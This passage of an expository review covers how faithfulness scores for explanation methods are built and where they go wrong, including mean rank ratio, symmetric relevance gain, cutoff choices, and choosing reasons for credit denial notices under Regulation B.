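$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R(a)}{M}$$

where $R(a)$ is the method's rank in setting $a$, from 0 for the lowest score to $M-1$ for the highest. For an area under the curve, a lower MRR is better. With three methods, a method that always wins gets 0 and one that always loses gets 0.67.

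Across all four datasets, the paper reports 0.29 for LRP (spread 0.14), 0.31 for KernelSHAP (spread 0.31) and 0.41 for Saliency (spread 0.30). LRP's lead over KernelSHAP is only 0.02, much smaller than any of these spreads.

The MRR figures also conflict with the paper's area scores. On FashionMNIST, LRP has an MRR of 0.33 with zero spread, which would mean it came second in every setting, but it came last at the base setting. Saliency has the worst MRR of the three methods, 0.44, even though it had the lowest area in every published comparison on that dataset.

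An error in the ranking step would explain this. Number the methods 0, 1 and 2 in the order LRP, Saliency, KernelSHAP, and suppose the code listed these numbers in rank order instead of recording each method's rank. If Saliency came first in all 18 settings, KernelSHAP second in 12 and LRP second in six, the error would produce averages of 0.33, 0.44 and 0.22 with spreads of 0.00, 0.31 and 0.31, exactly as published. The correct averages would be 0 for Saliency, 0.44 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LRP. The same error would reproduce the MNIST figures to within 0.01, and Saliency would come out best there too. The other two datasets don't fit exactly, so the error is still an inference, but the published order of the methods is not reliable.

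The idea behind MRR doesn't depend on those figures. A method has to do well in many settings to get a good average, which makes it harder to promote a method by picking one setting. But the evaluator has to run every method in every setting, and someone still has to choose the settings. Two of the three replacements here are kinds of noise, so noise gets two-thirds of the weight. Swapping one kind of noise for a second kind of blur could change the result.

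Ranks also discard margins, so a lead of 2% counts as much as a lead of 30%. They also depend on which methods are compared. Suppose method P beats method Q in 10 of 18 settings, which gives P the better average rank. Now add a method R that comes last whenever P wins and second whenever Q wins. Counting first place as 0, P's ranks add up to 16 and Q's to 10, so Q now has the better average rank, even though the results for P and Q are the same.

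Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that MRR requires extra computation and depends on which methods are included, and say that its values can't be compared across tasks. They also warn that a poor choice of settings could make manipulation easier. On a poster about the work, they make the stronger claim that ranking "removes the possibility for manipulation", which contradicts these limits.

### Separating the replacement from the ranking

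Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, try to build a score that depends less on the replacement in the first place. They ran 40 versions of the removal test on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five replacements, four numbers of image regions and two networks. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods. Removing the least important first produced 23. Among three well-known methods, integrated gradients could come first or last:

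| Replacement | Ranking, most important removed first | Ranking, least important removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training image | integrated gradients, LRP, Saliency | LRP, Saliency, integrated gradients |
| Content generated by a diffusion model | LRP, Saliency, integrated gradients | integrated gradients, LRP, Saliency |

A diffusion model is an image generator, which here fills each gap to match the rest of the picture.

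Their explanation starts from $R$, the area under the curve when the evaluator removes regions in random order. A harsh replacement quickly destroys the model's original prediction, so $R$ is low, while a gentle one keeps $R$ high. Blücher and colleagues found that changing the replacement changed $R$ by 0.188 on average, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

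The value of $R$ limits what each test can detect. If the evaluator removes the most important regions first, a good explanation should give an area below $R$, but the area can't fall below zero, so the largest possible gain is $R$. If the evaluator removes the least important regions first, the area should be above $R$, and the largest possible gain is $1-R$. With a harsh replacement and an $R$ of 0.1, the first test has a range of only 0.1 to separate good explanations from random ones, while the second has 0.9. With a gentle replacement and a high $R$, the first test has the wider range.

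Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two gains, and $R$ cancels out:

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{LIF} - R) + (R - \text{MIF}) = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}$$

LIF is the area when the least influential features are removed first, MIF is the area when the most influential are removed first, and SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain. A higher SRG is better, and a random explanation scores about zero. Across the 40 versions, SRG produced seven different rankings instead of 17 or 23, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across versions fell to about a twentieth of its value for either gain alone.

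This is good evidence that SRG reduces the influence of the replacement. Blücher and colleagues say it resolves the disagreement, but consistent rankings can still be wrong. For example, ranking the methods alphabetically would give the same result in all 40 versions. SRG also gives equal weight to two tests that resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Shanklin and colleagues treat as tests of different claims.

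The grid of cutoffs can also change which attribution ranks higher. In the four-token example, SRG ranks attribution B above A on the full grid, 0.2125 to 0.1625, but ranks A above B, 0.15 to 0.05, if the evaluator tests only *k* = 1 and *k* = 4.

Blücher and colleagues also use $R$ to judge replacements, treating a high value as a sign that the model's outputs on the altered images are reliable. The diffusion model did best by this measure. But a replacement that restored the original pixels perfectly would do even better, despite removing nothing. If an image generator repaints a bird's wing based on the rest of the bird, $R$ stays high partly because the generator has put back information the evaluator meant to remove.

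Attribution methods that replace parts of the input have a further advantage when the test uses the same replacement. In a test that filled gaps from neighbouring pixels, Shapley values computed with the same method of filling had an SRG of 0.47. Shapley values computed with the dataset's mean colour scored 0.40, and LRP scored 0.35. The matching replacement therefore accounts for more than half of the lead over LRP, although Shapley values scored higher than LRP even without it.

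### Fixed protocols and methods trained on the score

A shared protocol, with settings published in advance, would prevent evaluators from choosing settings after seeing the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of results built on existing toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI. Researchers have not agreed on such a protocol. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) describes a lack of standard frameworks, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) says that inconsistent evaluation still makes it hard to compare methods. Quantus alone offers more than 30 metrics, so two researchers can use the same toolkit and run different tests.

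Fixing the settings also doesn't make them less arbitrary. On MNIST, a protocol that specified uniform noise would always put Saliency first, and one that specified blur would always put LRP first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings in general are highly sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes an easier remedy, a reporting checklist that lets readers see which choices lie behind a score. The checklist would reveal selective reporting only if evaluators also listed the settings they tried and left out.

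Once a score becomes standard, researchers can train explanation methods to do well on it. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, a network that produces attributions for another model. During training, the method draws the evaluator's cutoff *k* at random, keeps the top *k* features, masks the rest and adjusts the network so that the model's output stays close to the original. Because *k* varies over its whole range, this amounts to training on the area under the insertion curve. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains directly on deletion and insertion.

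This approach is sensible if the area measures faithfulness well, but a high area then partly shows that the training worked. If the score is flawed, training can raise it without making explanations more faithful. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, an obviously incorrect attribution that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics.

Møller and colleagues also evaluate Ra-NEM on tests it wasn't trained on. In one, the evaluator randomises the model's parameters and checks whether the attributions change. Ra-NEM passes, which shows that its attributions depend on what the model learned, but an attribution could pass this test and still rank the features in the wrong order.

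## When a cutoff can be justified

If a refusal letter has room for only one reason, the test at *k* = 1 is the right one, because the applicant never sees the second reason. An area score also gives weight to longer lists that nobody will receive, so it can favour the worse explanation for that letter. In the four-token example, attribution B has the higher area score. But the letter would name *a* under attribution A and *b* under attribution B, and removing *a* has three times the effect of removing *b*.

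The evaluator still has to show that the chosen number comes from how people will use the explanation. American lenders' credit refusal letters are a useful test because the law regulates what they contain.

### The credit denial notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice, which either gives the principal reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them. Shanklin and colleagues trace the requirement to 1976 and say it is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances. They report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, changed Regulation B in 2026 but kept the notice requirement.

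A lender's reasons for turning down an applicant must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender can't simply tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score. A sample form from the CFPB has a checklist of reasons, such as too few credit references.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't require a specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders that use a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The regulation therefore suggests a maximum but doesn't fix *k*. A lender that always stopped at four would leave out a principal reason if there were five.

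The CFPB also accepts more than one way to select the reasons. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Average of all applicants |
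|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Use of available credit | 20 | 24 | 32 |

Compared with applicants near the passing score, this applicant falls short by 8 points on credit history and 4 on use of available credit. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 10 points on credit history and 12 on use of available credit. A letter limited to one reason would therefore cite credit history under the first comparison and use of available credit under the second, even though the applicant's record and the number of reasons stayed the same.

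### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for models that are more complicated than a points table. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
2. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the log-odds of default.
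3. Average each factor's change over every possible order of switching.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The averages are baseline Shapley contributions, and they add up to the difference between the applicant and the reference. Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated data, with a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 25%. They combined ten correlated measures into five factors. The table gives each factor's share of the difference for two refused applicants:

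| Factor | Applicant 1 (risk 29.4%) | Applicant 2 (risk 85.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Balance | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Past-due accounts | 0.0% | 75.7% |

Two reasons work well for both applicants, and four is a sensible maximum here but a poor fixed value of *k*. If the letter always listed four, applicant 1's would include use of available credit as a principal reason, although it accounts for only 0.5% of the difference. For applicant 2, only two factors raised the predicted risk, so even a third reason would be wrong.

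The number of reasons also depends on what counts as one reason. Before Nair and colleagues combined the measures, applicant 2's top two reasons were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31.3%) and the total amount past due (28.9%). Both concern late payment, so a two-reason letter would have left out credit history. After the measures were combined, credit history became the second reason.

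### The argument from use

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to test a general argument about how to choose a faithfulness score. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and an evaluator can judge accuracy only against a definite claim.
2. A list of features or importance values doesn't determine its own claim. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the named features or that those features are enough to support it. An attribution could be a forecast of changes in the output, a ranking, or a way to select a set.
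3. The general requirement to be faithful doesn't supply the missing claim.
4. The claim, and the test that fits it, must therefore be justified by how people will use the explanation.

They accept three kinds of justification: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what rules govern it, and what purposes it serves.

To show where these justifications are needed, they write each score in a common form:

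$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $s$ is the model's score. The first component, $\nu$, determines which comparisons $\omega$ the evaluator makes between the original input and altered ones. The second, $\ell$, is the assessment of each comparison, such as the fall in the model's score. The third, $\mathcal{A}$, combines the assessments into one number, usually their mean.

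Comprehensiveness at a fixed *k* makes one comparison. AOPC makes comparisons at several values of *k* and assesses each one as comprehensiveness does. A fixed cutoff and an area score therefore differ only in which comparisons they make, and both need a justification.

The second premise is convincing for a bare list of words but weaker for some attributions. Integrated gradients values, for example, add up to a known difference in the model's output, so the method itself gives them some meaning.

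Shanklin and colleagues also rewrote eight existing scores in this form, and concluded that researchers share one concept of faithfulness but specify it differently. They reached that conclusion partly because of which scores they included. Their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. They acknowledge that someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation could have a different concept of faithfulness.

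### What the credit notice settles

For notices of a fixed length, Shanklin and colleagues prove that ranking them by average Shapley contribution gives the same order as this score:

$$\text{Faith}(N) = \underset{D \sim \kappa}{\text{corr}}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the set of *k* factors the notice names, $D$ is a random group of factors that the evaluator switches to the reference values, and $s$ is the log-odds of default. The score, a variant of faithfulness correlation, is high if the predicted risk tends to fall further when $D$ contains more of the named factors.

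The distribution $\kappa$ determines how often the evaluator switches groups of each size. With five factors, groups of one and groups of four each get 30% of the weight, and groups of two and groups of three each get 20%. The bank's procedure therefore averages over four sizes even when the notice always has the same length. The length of the notice fixes how many reasons the applicant sees, but how many factors the evaluator switches at once is a separate choice.

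Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to set one choice, the reference profile, close to the lender's limit for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving them, and the applicant needs to know where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the demonstration used the 75th percentile of each measure, a profile with a default risk of only 1.6%. On the log-odds scale, applicant 1 is 3.24 above that profile but only 0.22 above the lender's limit. About 93% of the difference being explained is therefore between the reference and the limit, and has little to do with why this applicant narrowly missed approval.

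The regulation supports this choice less firmly than the purposes do, since the CFPB also allows a comparison with all applicants. Even among applicants near the passing mark, the choice of reference group can change which factor contributes most. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of those who had just passed, but revolving credit contributed most when the sample was limited to those with more similar payment histories. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov note that the Shapley calculation doesn't determine which group to use.

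Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency and inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally between the interacting factors, giving each 2, so a two-reason notice names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would remove the full 4. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

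Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The four-token example is close to this case. Selecting tokens by individual effect would give *a* and *b*, whose joint removal lowers the probability by 0.35, while selecting by Shapley value would give *b* and *c*, whose joint removal lowers it by 0.70.

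Comprehensiveness at the length of the notice avoids both problems in these examples. In the credit case, it would select delinquency and either of the interacting factors, which together account for 7 points of log-odds, compared with 5.5 for the Shapley notice. In the four-token example, it would select *b* and *c*. It is a good test if the notice is meant to show which changes would help most. But it assumes that the applicant can change everything the notice names, and the regulation doesn't define a principal reason in those terms.

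Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and the aggregation to future work. They also treat the notice length as given and don't argue for any particular value of *k*.

### Whether the argument permits any score

If a score only has to suit some use, an evaluator might be able to defend whichever score gives the result they prefer. The formal framework does little to prevent this. For example, a score that reverses comprehensiveness would reward an explanation when removing its features raises the model's probability. This score meets all four of Shanklin and colleagues' formal conditions, even though it would rank the useless token *d* above *a*.

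The protection has to come from the claim, because once an evaluator states what a list of words means, most scores become hard to defend. For example, reversed comprehensiveness is a sensible test of words that counted against a prediction, but useless for words that supposedly supported it. In the credit case, the same reasoning counts against a reference far above the passing mark, even though the bank used that reference in its own demonstration.

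The purposes of a notice can conflict, and Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule for weighing them, so the choice doesn't reduce to one score. A lender could calculate the reasons under several references or treatments of interaction, pick the most convenient notice, and then cite whichever purpose supports it. Stating and justifying the choices before seeing the results would make this harder. If two choices are still equally defensible, the evaluator can report both results.

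### Finding the cutoff in the attribution

When no rule or display limits the size of an explanation, researchers have tried to derive a size from the data. Kamp and colleagues' flexible rule does this by selecting an attribution's peaks, the tokens that score above both their neighbours and the sentence average.

The rule gave average values of *k* close to four, the number of words that people highlighted per sentence pair, so Kamp and colleagues suggest it as a substitute when nobody has collected human highlights. However, it did not improve agreement between methods compared with a fixed *k* above 5.

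Instead of one number, the rule requires choosing how many neighbours to compare and how high a peak must be. It also makes the result depend on word order. Attribution B gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Only *b* is a peak, because *c* is next to a higher value. If the same tokens appeared in the order *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, both *b* and *c* would be peaks (counting the first token as a peak if it exceeds its only neighbour). If the model responded to removals as before, B's comprehensiveness would rise from 0.10 to 0.70 with the same attribution values.

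*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* refines the rule by treating a run of adjacent high-scoring tokens as one signal and keeping only the highest-scoring one. This is reasonable for displaying an explanation, since highlighting every word of a phrase may add little, but it is riskier in a removal test because the model may recover the removed information from the rest of the phrase.

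Dynamic sizes can also make a removal test unfair. The peak rule selected more tokens for integrated gradients than for SHAP, which would give integrated gradients an advantage on comprehensiveness even if its ranking were no better.

### Finding the cutoff by running the model

An evaluator can also choose a length for each input by removing top-ranked features until the model's score has fallen by a required amount. The length then depends on the model's behaviour instead of the shape of the attribution, but the evaluator must still choose the required fall. In the four-token example, a required fall of 0.25 gives attribution A a one-token rationale and B a two-token one. Raising it to 0.50 gives A three tokens and leaves B at two, so the choice changes which method explains the output with fewer tokens. The verdict cutoff determines the selection cutoff, as it does for circuits that must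 reach 80% faithfulness.

A lender's own approval limit is a natural value for that verdict cutoff. The evaluator could name the fewest factors that would have to change to bring the applicant within the limit. Applicant 1 is 0.22 above it on the log-odds scale, and credit history contributes 1.93. Applicant 2 is 2.90 above it, and past-due accounts contribute 4.48. One factor would probably be enough in each case, although a Shapley contribution is an average, not the exact effect of changing a factor. But a one-reason letter would leave out inquiries for applicant 1 and credit history for applicant 2, each of which accounts for at least 30% of the difference. The limit is not arbitrary, but using it this way identifies a change that would reverse the decision rather than the principal reasons for it.

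### Equalising the number of tokens

Comparing different kinds of explanation requires a cutoff that treats them equally. Sun and colleagues compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Their dynamic threshold is the number of distinct tokens in the top *k* phrase pairs for input $x$:

$$\theta_{x,k} = \big|\,T_{\text{phrases}}(x,k)\,\big|$$

The evaluator then uses this number of tokens for every format. A random baseline removes the average number of tokens across the dataset.

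Sun and colleagues used this threshold with two language models, on SNLI and on a fact-checking dataset. Single tokens scored better on comprehensiveness, while phrase pairs scored better on sufficiency. Each format used the same number of tokens, so the difference is unlikely to be simply an effect of explanation length.

The threshold still depends on *k* and on the algorithm that groups tokens into phrases. An algorithm that produced longer phrases would raise $\theta$ and require larger removals for every format, including single tokens.

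Matching the number of tokens is the right way to find out which format identifies important text more efficiently. But a designer deciding whether to show users three words or three phrases needs to know how faithful each display is at the size users will see, even though the two contain different amounts of text.
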